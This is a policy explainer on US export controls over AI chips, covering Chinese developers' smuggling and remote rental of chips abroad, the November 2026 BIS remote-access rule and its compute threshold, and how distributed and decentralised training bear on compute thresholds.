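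Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the grey market is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it. Smuggling grew between 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to the temporary restriction on H20s, and the authorities have since disrupted several large operations. Legal H200 sales may also take customers from the smugglers, but they supply computing power that the controls had withheld. Smugglers would still have a market for the B200 and its successors, which made up about half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. American companies still need a licence to sell those chips to China, and officials refuse applications by default.

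## Chinese AI companies renting chips abroad

Chinese developers can also use advanced chips without bringing them into China, by renting them remotely in another country (called remote access). Another company owns the chips and keeps them in a data centre in, for example, Malaysia or Japan. The developer sends in its code and data and gets back a trained model. US law allowed this until 19 November 2026, so the developers had much less to hide than smugglers do. A supplier now needs a US licence to send chips to a foreign data centre that rents large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

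Tencent, the Chinese internet company, rented about as much compute as 34,000 H100s under one contract, enough for a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP. Such rentals are in addition to the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate.

### Why renting was lawful

US export controls apply to items such as chips, servers, software and technical data. Sending an item out of the United States is an export, and sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport. A developer in Shanghai who logs in to a server in Jakarta receives no chip, so the question was whether the server's owner was exporting anything by letting the developer use it.

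BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity falls outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), an alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes how BIS extended this reasoning. If a customer used rented capacity to create controlled technical data and then sent that data abroad, the customer was the exporter, not the cloud provider. BIS added in 2011 that the provider therefore needed no licence for foreign IT staff who could see such data on its network. The 2014 opinion allowed customers abroad to use software on a provider's server, provided they didn't download it.

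Latham & Watkins note that these opinions dealt with particular facts and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for cloud computing. The opinions mattered little to AI until October 2022, when the United States began restricting chip sales to China. A company headquartered in China later needed a licence to put its own H100s in a Malaysian data centre, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner without one.

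The US government knew about this gap and left it open. Parekh, a technology commentator, argues in *AI* (2026) that the government largely chose the system that let Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, suggests that the government may have gained a view of what Chinese companies were doing, sales for American firms, and a restriction it could impose later. Tan adds that BIS could have set conditions on remote access when it licensed chips going abroad, but had not historically done so.

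### The known deals

Most of what outsiders know about these rentals comes from press reports. The table converts reported chip counts into the number of H100s with the same total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power used in export controls. It assumes that INF Tech's chips were B200s. The last column uses the same 40% utilisation as the earlier estimates.

| Customer | Where or from whom | Chips | H100s with the same TPP | Training compute in 90 days |
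|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | about 2,300 Blackwell | about 5,200 | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Tencent | a Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200 | about 34,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Alibaba | Southeast Asia | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| ByteDance | Southeast Asia | no figure | no figure | no figure |

INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that trains AI for finance and science. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that it was using the Indonesian chips, and Tan dates Tencent's $1.2 billion deal to December. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL.

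Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, also reportedly sought chips from European neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Hess (2026) described these approaches in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, published ten days before BIS released the new rule. The reports describe inquiries and don't establish that Moonshot signed a contract.

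Tan doubts that remote access gives any single customer much computing power, because INF Tech's 2,300 chips could fine-tune a frontier model but were "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. This understates what the chips could do, since a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would need only about six times as many, and Tencent's contract covers more than that.

Tencent's deal also compares well with smuggling on price. At smugglers' prices, the H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion, and the buyer would still have to house and power them. Tencent legally rented slightly more compute in a provider's data centre for $1.2 billion.

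Short rentals could cost even less. A price index cited by The Business Times put Nvidia's B300, which is about as fast as the B200 in 16-bit arithmetic, at $7.19 an hour in late November. Fifteen thousand of them would cost about $233 million for 90 days. But few providers may be willing to rent out so many chips so briefly. Much of Southeast Asia's new capacity will serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years, according to Tan, so any new restriction was bound to affect contracts already running.

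### Earlier attempts to control remote access

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and those customers' owners, and to report any foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would also have applied to foreign firms that resold American cloud services. But it would not have covered a Malaysian or Japanese company that rented out Nvidia chips it had bought itself, and the best-known rentals came from such companies.

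A year later, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and also controlled the weights of certain advanced models (the numbers a model learns in training). Many countries would have received an allocation of compute, measured in TPP. According to the bureau's guidance, approved data-centre companies would get their own allocations, which would not count against the host country's. Capping the chips in a country also limits how many anyone can rent there, even if officials know nothing about the customers.

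That approach affected many buyers who had no connection with China. In its comments on the rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association called it "poorly calibrated" and complained that officials had written it without formal consultation (SIA, 2025). European Union officials feared losing access to chips they needed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the licensing requirements, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Most of the rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally removed it.

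Congress has tried to change the law. The House of Representatives passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. A companion bill in the Senate has sponsors from both parties.

The act would let BIS regulate a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item "through a network connection" if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Latham & Watkins point out that the act doesn't specify any controls. BIS would still have to decide which chips, customers and uses need a licence. It could write narrow rules for AI training or much broader ones, since the authority would also cover controlled items other than chips.

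Senator Dave McCormick, one of the sponsors, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when a foreign company trains a model on chips it doesn't possess. Tan took a different view of chips abroad, because BIS can restrict their use through the export licences it issues. BIS imposed similar restrictions in November 2026, without waiting for the Senate to act.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

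The Bureau of Industry and Security released the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November. It took effect three days later, before the public had a chance to comment. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had reported that officials might share a draft with industry as early as September.

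BIS did not overturn its 2009 opinion or declare that renting out a chip is an export. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, but the licence requirement applies to supplying the chips. Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a supplier needs a licence if all of these conditions hold:

- It is exporting or reexporting advanced AI chips, or transferring them within a foreign country. Servers that contain such chips count too.
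- It has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide computing power to companies from China or certain other countries.
- The computing power provided to those companies exceeds 12,000,000 TPP.

US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company has deliberately avoided finding out. A server maker therefore can't protect itself by never asking who will use the machines. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them.

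The restricted countries are those in Country Group D:5, which are under US arms embargoes, plus Macau. The group has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A customer falls under the restrictions if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of these countries. ByteDance's parent is in Beijing, so a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese even if it signs the contract and pays the bills there.

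The 12,000,000 TPP can be in one data centre or spread across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with several connected buildings may therefore have to add up the computing power it provides to Chinese customers from all of them.

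The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive. If a centre built for Malaysian banks starts renting to Alibaba above the limit, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if it took no part in the original sale. American chips in foreign-made servers are covered too, because the rule has no exemption for products with a small share of American parts.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". BIS can't take back chips already in Johor, but it can stop the operator from getting more, which matters much more to a company that is still expanding than to one that has finished building. BIS also made statements, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable, about the legal status of earlier deployments,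 so operators who relied on the old opinions could still face enforcement.

BIS will consider applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos users see, because it does not consider them a comparable threat. The exemption could be important for ByteDance, whose TikTok depends on recommendations, and for Alibaba's online shops. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether companies comply, because the same chips could rank videos during the day and train a language model at night.

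Whoever the customers are, a separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers smuggling unusually likely. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), but the exemption doesn't cover the rest of the rule. Microsoft, for example, could bring chips to Johor in Malaysia without a licence, but would still need one if it knew it would provide more than 12,000,000 TPP there to Chinese companies.

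BIS also threatened to penalize governments that tolerate evasion, possibly with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. The threat gives Malaysia a reason it previously lacked to enforce an American rule.

According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen this happen before. BIS must still process the applications and find the violations.

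### How much compute the threshold allows

An H100's exact TPP is 15,824, so the threshold is equal to about 758 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would perform about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, roughly a fortieth of a 10^26 FLOP training run, and about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in nine months. Using 8-bit arithmetic could double both figures without changing the total processing performance (TPP).

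This limit is low by industry standards. With overheads, 758 H100s draw about 1.1 MW, and the Nusajaya campus in Johor has the computing capacity of 584,000 H100s. INF Tech's 2,300 chips are about seven times the limit in computing capacity, and Tencent's 15,000 are 45 times. A start-up that fine-tunes existing models or trains small ones could stay below the limit, but a company training a frontier model at a single site could not.

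The 12,000,000 TPP limit covers total computing power, so it won't loosen much as chips improve, unlike the 20 MW limit in the proposed American moratoriums. About 333 B200s have the same TPP as 758 H100s. Better training methods would still let a developer do more within the limit.

BIS applies the limit to the total compute that a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, provides to Chinese-owned customers. If a developer rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers, it might appear to each provider to be below the limit. Whether the developer could use the chips together depends on how well training works over slow connections, and on whether BIS would treat data centres as linked when only the customer's job connects them.

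### The first effects

The clearest forecast comes from anonymous sources familiar with Moonshot, who told reporters that the company now leaves about six months between major releases and expects this to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. This is the worst case, as BIS might license some of Moonshot's providers. The Business Times published the forecast on 26 November, when the 90 days had barely begun.

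Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, is already late with GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. The new rule can't have caused most of the delay, because it took effect only on the 19th. One of the people familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to American companies' defences against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing Chinese developers from collecting those answers.

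The rule could add to the delay. Z.AI had hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the restrictions could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. It has since released GLM-5.4, which is based on a model with 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models three or four times larger, which, if true, would partly offset the lost compute.

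Chip suppliers and lenders reacted faster than developers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes suppliers and investors pulling back from anything related to China. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. It also reports that banks have paused related loans and that Nvidia told its partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries.

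These figures probably overstate the lasting effect on Chinese developers. A delayed contract may still go ahead once the supplier has a licence. The halt in shipments also affects local companies with no Chinese customers, because every buyer in the five countries now needs a licence unless it is headquartered in the United States.

The Business Times reported that data-centre operators in Asia have begun approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. The rental price of a B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. Prices would be expected to fall if Chinese customers were withdrawing, but a single price series over a few weeks can't show the cause. The operators will lose little if American companies take over the capacity.

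Malaysia's government planned to alert data centres to the risk of dealing with companies on US blacklists. The rule is broader and applies to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China.

SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and use foreign data centres to run them for customers. Running a model is easier to split among separate sites than training one. The rule covers both, but a service spread over small, unconnected sites could more easily stay below the limit at each one.

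### Arguments over the rule

Supporters argue that it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip but let the buyer rent it. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar called the rule an important step in closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. The Tencent deal partly supports the argument against allowing rentals, because a single contract provided enough compute for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

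Critics worry that the United States will lose information about what Chinese developers are doing. American law allows intelligence agencies to collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so a Chinese company that rents from one may reveal something about its models. Tan considers the value of this information an open question. The loss seems modest for data centres abroad, which Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer because Washington can see less there. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what their customers compute. BIS could even learn more from licence applications than it knew before, at least about the companies that apply.

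The visibility argument becomes stronger if training moves back to China. The United States has some influence over a provider in Johor that wants more Nvidia chips, but very little over a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei chips. Developers might also turn to smugglers. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have already reached China.

China could also retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). When the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, partly in response to American tariffs. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs. The two governments then suspended their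 measures for a year.

Some supporters reply that controlling remote access gives Washington something to bargain with, since the earlier truce involved suspending export controls in return for rare earths. But if the government trades the rule away, it no longer restricts that access. Tan warned in May that the United States could use such a restriction only once and might waste it by acting early. Case-by-case licensing makes the choice less final, because BIS can approve more or fewer applications as relations change.

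Another objection is that the rule will encourage foreign data centres to buy Chinese chips, which come without American conditions on who may use them. This is a long-term risk in Southeast Asia, where the market for shared data-centre space is growing quickly. It is less likely in the next year or two, because Chinese suppliers can't make enough chips for their own market and have few to export. Beijing was already pressing its companies to use domestic chips before the rule existed, so the rule can at most strengthen that policy.

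Customer checks will cost cloud providers money, and shell companies can make a customer's real owner hard to identify. Tan notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found BIS already stretched by enforcing hardware controls, so much of the work will fall on the providers. Tan suggested requiring strict checks only above a compute threshold, and the rule roughly does this. Providers should be able to afford checks on large contracts, since renting 200 B300s for a year at the November price costs about $12.6 million. The bigger problem is that providers have a financial reason not to investigate customers thoroughly, and BIS has few people to check their work.

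Host countries may resent the rule even if they comply. It lets the US government decide which customers a data centre in Johor or Bangkok may serve, and the host loses revenue if a customer is refused. In the five countries, American cloud companies keep easier access to chips than local competitors do, which will make it harder to present the rule purely as a security measure.

The rule also does little to restrict data centres in the United States. An American company that buys chips and installs them at home isn't exporting them, so it doesn't need a licence from BIS. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably rent some chips there already, although little information is public, and warned that a rule covering only foreign data centres would encourage them to rent more. This gap is easier to monitor than the one in Southeast Asia because the US government can investigate domestic providers.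 Closing it would probably require the Remote Access Security Act, which is among the legislation SemiAnalysis expects next.

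## Training spread over many sites

A developer who can't get enough chips in one place can try to train a model on chips at several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this that are often confused in policy debates. In distributed training, one company runs the job across several of its own large data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many parties pool their machines over the internet with no central coordinator.

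Distributed training mainly weakens controls on electricity and building sites. Decentralised training could also leave a regulator with no single company to inspect or fine, but the runs so far have been small. Covenant-72B, apparently the largest training run completed over the internet, used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4.

### Why training usually happens in one place

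A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To train faster, developers give each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. After every batch, each group computes changes to its parameters, and the groups exchange and average these changes so that the copies stay identical. A large run repeats this exchange hundreds of thousands of times, and each exchange involves as many numbers as the model has parameters.

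Inside a data centre, very fast cables carry this traffic. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what would happen over ordinary internet lines that upload 60 megabits per second (Mbps). Its example is a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. For each update, a participant has to send and receive 671 billion numbers of 32 bits each:

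2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10^6 bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

Training the model requires about 235,000 updates, so communication alone would take about 5,000 years. If each exchange over the same connection were limited to ten minutes, the largest model that could be trained would have about 600 million parameters.

### How low-communication training works

Low-communication training makes the exchanges rarer and smaller. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which researchers published in 2023. Every site starts with the same parameters and trains on its own data for many steps without contacting the others. It then calculates how far its copy has moved from the starting point, and the sites average these differences:

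Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

Here M is the number of sites, θ_start is the shared starting point, and θ_m is the set of parameters that site m has reached. A second optimiser turns the average difference into new parameters by applying it to the starting point, taking account of the direction of earlier rounds. All the sites continue from the result.

DiLoCo found that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In the DeepSeek example, that would reduce 5,000 years of communication to about ten. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32 would reduce it to around 16 months. Developers can cut traffic further by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later round. Covenant-72B sent 64 of every 4,096 values and used 14 bits for each, including its position, which reduced the traffic 146-fold. Other versions send one part of the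 model at a time while the chips keep training, which reduces waiting time.

Nobody has trained a model of DeepSeek-V3's size over home internet lines, and the small losses from each technique could add up. The copies also drift apart between exchanges, which makes the average less useful as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI reports that going from one node (a participating machine or cluster) to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5, a loss of one third. If every further eightfold increase cost as much, 10,000 nodes would need about six times the FLOP of a single site:

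1.5^(ln 10,000 ÷ ln 8) ≈ 6

That is a naive extrapolation, far beyond anything researchers have tested, and newer methods may waste less compute. But a legal threshold counts all the operations a developer performs, including the wasted ones. At a sixfold penalty, a run spread over 10,000 nodes would reach 10^25 FLOP with a model no better than one a single site could train with 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

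### What the internet runs have achieved

The table covers the main attempts to train a language model from scratch over the internet. It also includes Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally, for comparison. A token is a word or part of a word. The compute figures use the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

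| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 67.1% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 FLOP | no figure |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 65.6% |

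The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 H100s at 14 nodes. The nodes trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for about eight minutes. The model is weak for its size, but Epoch AI estimates that it is about as capable as a conventionally trained model that used a similar amount of compute. Its weakness is therefore probably due more to how little compute it used than to being trained over the internet.

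Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU. Its developer, Nous Research, had mainly wanted to prove that such a run was possible. The company announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it would now train several models with more attention to performance.

Covenant-72B is much stronger evidence that the method works. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. At least 70 participants did, with an average of about 17 and a maximum of 20 contributing to each round. They needed only 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of training, over connections with download speeds of 500 Mbps and upload speeds of 110 Mbps. The resulting model performs about as well as Llama 2 70B and K2, two conventionally trained models of similar size, though Llama 2 dates from 2023, nearly three years earlier.

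BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the participants as anonymous people on home internet connections, but each had to supply at least eight Nvidia B200s, which together cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. Twenty such participants would have had 160 B200s, with the same total processing performance as about 360 H100s. At the reported pace, the run would have taken about 80 days, and renting the 160 B200s for that long would have cost about $1.9 million. A company with that much money could have rented the chips from one cloud provider.

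In DiLoCo, every participant must hold the whole model, which excludes anyone with a small machine. Cruz's own project, Orion-100B, instead divided the model into 16 consecutive parts and gave each part to a single A100, an older Nvidia chip that rents for about $1.25 an hour. The run used 48 A100s in five American data centres and trained about 65% as fast as it would have with the chips in one building. Cruz's team stopped it after two days to save money. Orion-100B has the most parameters of these runs, but it used about 1/700 as much compute as Covenant-72B and was never meant to produce a useful model.

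INTELLECT-2 used the internet for a later stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training favours the attempts that score well. The run started from an existing model with 32 billion parameters and used more than 800 nodes. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as the training itself. This step suits slow connections because nodes can work with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than the model it started from, though they can't tell whether decentralised training was the cause.

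Participants in Bittensor, the blockchain network behind Covenant-72B, planned a trillion-parameter training run for May 2026, but no finished model appears to have followed, and Covenant-72B seems to have kept the record into December. Conventional open projects have moved further ahead. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model with 23 billion parameters active at a time and 18 trillion tokens of training data, which implies about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times Covenant-72B's total.

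Training runs over the internet are also well below the legal thresholds. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's strictest duties begin, and less than a two-hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

### Linking one company's large data centres

A company that owns all the sites can install fast connections, choose matching hardware and trust every participant. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

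Google DeepMind has also improved DiLoCo for this purpose. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), each site sends pieces of its model to a central synchroniser, which doesn't wait for slow or broken sites. The others keep training, and a site that fails can catch up later. In experiments with eight groups of chips, the method matched conventional training on models of up to 9 billion parameters, which suggests that the one-third loss is avoidable at that scale. The paper's most dramatic results come from simulations of random failures among up to 2.4 million chips, while the real experiments used thousands of chips.

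*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The sites were connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing lines between data centres can provide. In a simulation of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Models trained with it averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventionally trained ones.

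Very large companies may not need such methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10 GW training run that would use 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times as much as Grok 4's training. The data centres would sit beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of optical fibre would connect them.

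The sites would exchange a full update about every five seconds. Light travels the length of the network in 24 milliseconds, so distance adds little delay. Capacity is a bigger problem, because each link would have to carry 30 times as much as a major transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. The exchanges would add at most five days to a 100-day training run.

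Dividing the run this way would do almost nothing to hide it. The smallest site would draw 300 MW, nearly seven times the power needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s. Inspectors could look for 23 large building projects instead of one, as well as trenches along major highways, which would require permits in several states. One company would own all of it and would have to buy millions of chips.

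Spreading training over many sites would make local limits on electricity much less effective. AEP Ohio's pause on new connections, for instance, could not have stopped a developer from placing a few hundred megawatts with each of several other utilities. Smaller sites may also open sooner, since requests to connect more than 200 MW take over 55 months in the United States. Companies still prefer a single campus where they can get the power, because a network adds points of failure and requires several sets of permits. Epoch AI expects them to link distant sites mainly when no single location can supply enough power.

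### Whether internet runs could catch up

Bandwidth will probably not be the first limit on decentralised training. To reduce its bandwidth needs, the INTELLECT-1 training run used only infrequent exchanges of updates and simple compression. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression could allow 64 times as much training compute over similar connections, and that exchanging updates while training continues could multiply this by another four. Together, these changes would take a run like INTELLECT-1 to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold.

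Finding the chips is harder. Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs had grown by about 20 times a year since 2020, compared with five times a year for frontier models, and were about 1,000 times smaller. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year:

years to catch up = ln(gap) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5)

A gap of exactly 1,000-fold would close in five years. Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold. It doubts that growth will last that long and uses two older networks to estimate how large decentralised training could become.

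Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers for protein simulations, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. Sustained for 100 days, that rate would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the EU threshold but a fifth of 10^26. Some 280,000 graphics chips provided most of the computing power, and about 6,000 H100s could match the project's peak rate at 40% utilisation. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation is a very different workload from AI training, so the total may overstate how much training such a network could do.

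Bitcoin shows how much people will build if a network pays them. Epoch AI values the mining industry's equipment and sites at about $30 billion, enough to build a gigawatt-scale AI data centre that could perform a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Mining machines can't train models, so investors would have to buy all new hardware. They would also need to trust that their payment would keep its value. Bittensor pays participants in its own currency, TAO, which lost between 20% and 28% of its value within twelve hours in April 2026, when the company that had led Covenant-72B left the network.

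From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their 2025 size, and that the current rate of growth could therefore last three to six years. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because at 20 times a year, 50-fold growth takes 1.3 years and 5,000-fold growth takes 2.8. After 2.8 years, frontier runs would have grown about 100-fold if their own trend held, and would still be around 20 times larger than decentralised runs that had grown 5,000-fold. This makes Epoch AI's main conclusion, that internet runs won't reach the frontier this decade, look better supported than its timeline suggests.

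Training runs over the internet are much closer to fixed legal thresholds than to the frontier. If their compute grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level, they would pass 10^25 FLOP in about a year and 10^26 in less than two. So far, runs in 2026 have not followed that trend. Covenant-72B did not clearly exceed the largest internet runs of 2025, which Epoch AI put at up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

### Splitting a run between cloud providers

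A developer could also rent chips from several cloud providers and train one model on all of them. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. Bank customers do something similar when they split a large deposit into small ones to avoid a report to the authorities.

Whether splitting a training run changes a developer's legal duties depends on what the law counts. The EU's threshold applies to all the compute used to train a model, wherever the chips are, so dividing the work among five providers leaves the total unchanged. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that regulators rely on developers' own figures and cannot check them independently. Splitting a run therefore benefits only a developer who lies about the total, by making the lie harder to expose.

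Know-your-customer checks are more vulnerable because they usually begin only when a customer rents a large amount of computing from one provider. If each provider supplies only a small share, none may have a duty to ask questions. For example, the US rule on chips rented abroad might not apply to ten unlinked rentals of 700 H100s each. Together, these would supply about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. After the loss that Epoch AI's figures imply for ten nodes, this would be equivalent to about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at a single site. A developer who split a run this way would therefore lose some effective compute but could still train a fairly large model.

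Definitions based on network speed can also treat the sites of a single training run as separate clusters. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, required reports on clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. Google's four regions exchanged updates at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, so they would probably have counted as separate clusters under such a definition.

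Governments could respond by requiring providers to share records of their larger customers. Under one proposal, each provider would count the hours a customer uses its chips and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. Adding the counts across providers would reveal a split training run if the customer used the same identity everywhere. Shell companies would make such runs harder to detect, as they do under the US rental rule, and providers in different countries would have to report to governments that trust one another.

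Network traffic is a second way to detect a split run, since its parts must contact each other or a common server. Low-communication training makes this traffic harder to spot. INTELLECT-1's nodes exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues think a developer could disguise the pattern further. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network activity has reached 95% accuracy in tests with cooperative users, but it is less accurate when a run is spread over several providers. Legislators could also make it an offence to split a run deliberately to stay under a limit, as banking laws often do for transactions. Prosecutors could then bring a case if an employee or provider reported the splitting, even if no single rental had crossed the limit.

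### What these methods mean for thresholds

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued against compute thresholds in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, late 2024). He said that anyone who wants to avoid customer checks can use the threshold to work out exactly how small to make each piece of a run. He also expected distributed training methods to improve, because large companies, start-ups, universities and Chinese developers all benefit from them. He thought attempts to control AI development would lead developers to hide much of it.

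Ball was unsure whether a training run could span data centres owned by different companies or combine different kinds of chips. Covenant-72B has since shown that independent owners can train a model together, and Google has mixed two generations of its chips without losing quality. Both results strengthen his argument, though the models were far smaller than those the thresholds are meant to cover.

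The compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz consider fears that distributed training will defeat compute controls overstated. In Transformer's article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they say that only about a dozen companies own enough compute, across all their sites, to train a frontier model. A government can track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips are installed. Cloud providers know who rents large amounts of compute from them and could share that information. According to the article, small data centres would still need conspicuous fibre projects to connect them.

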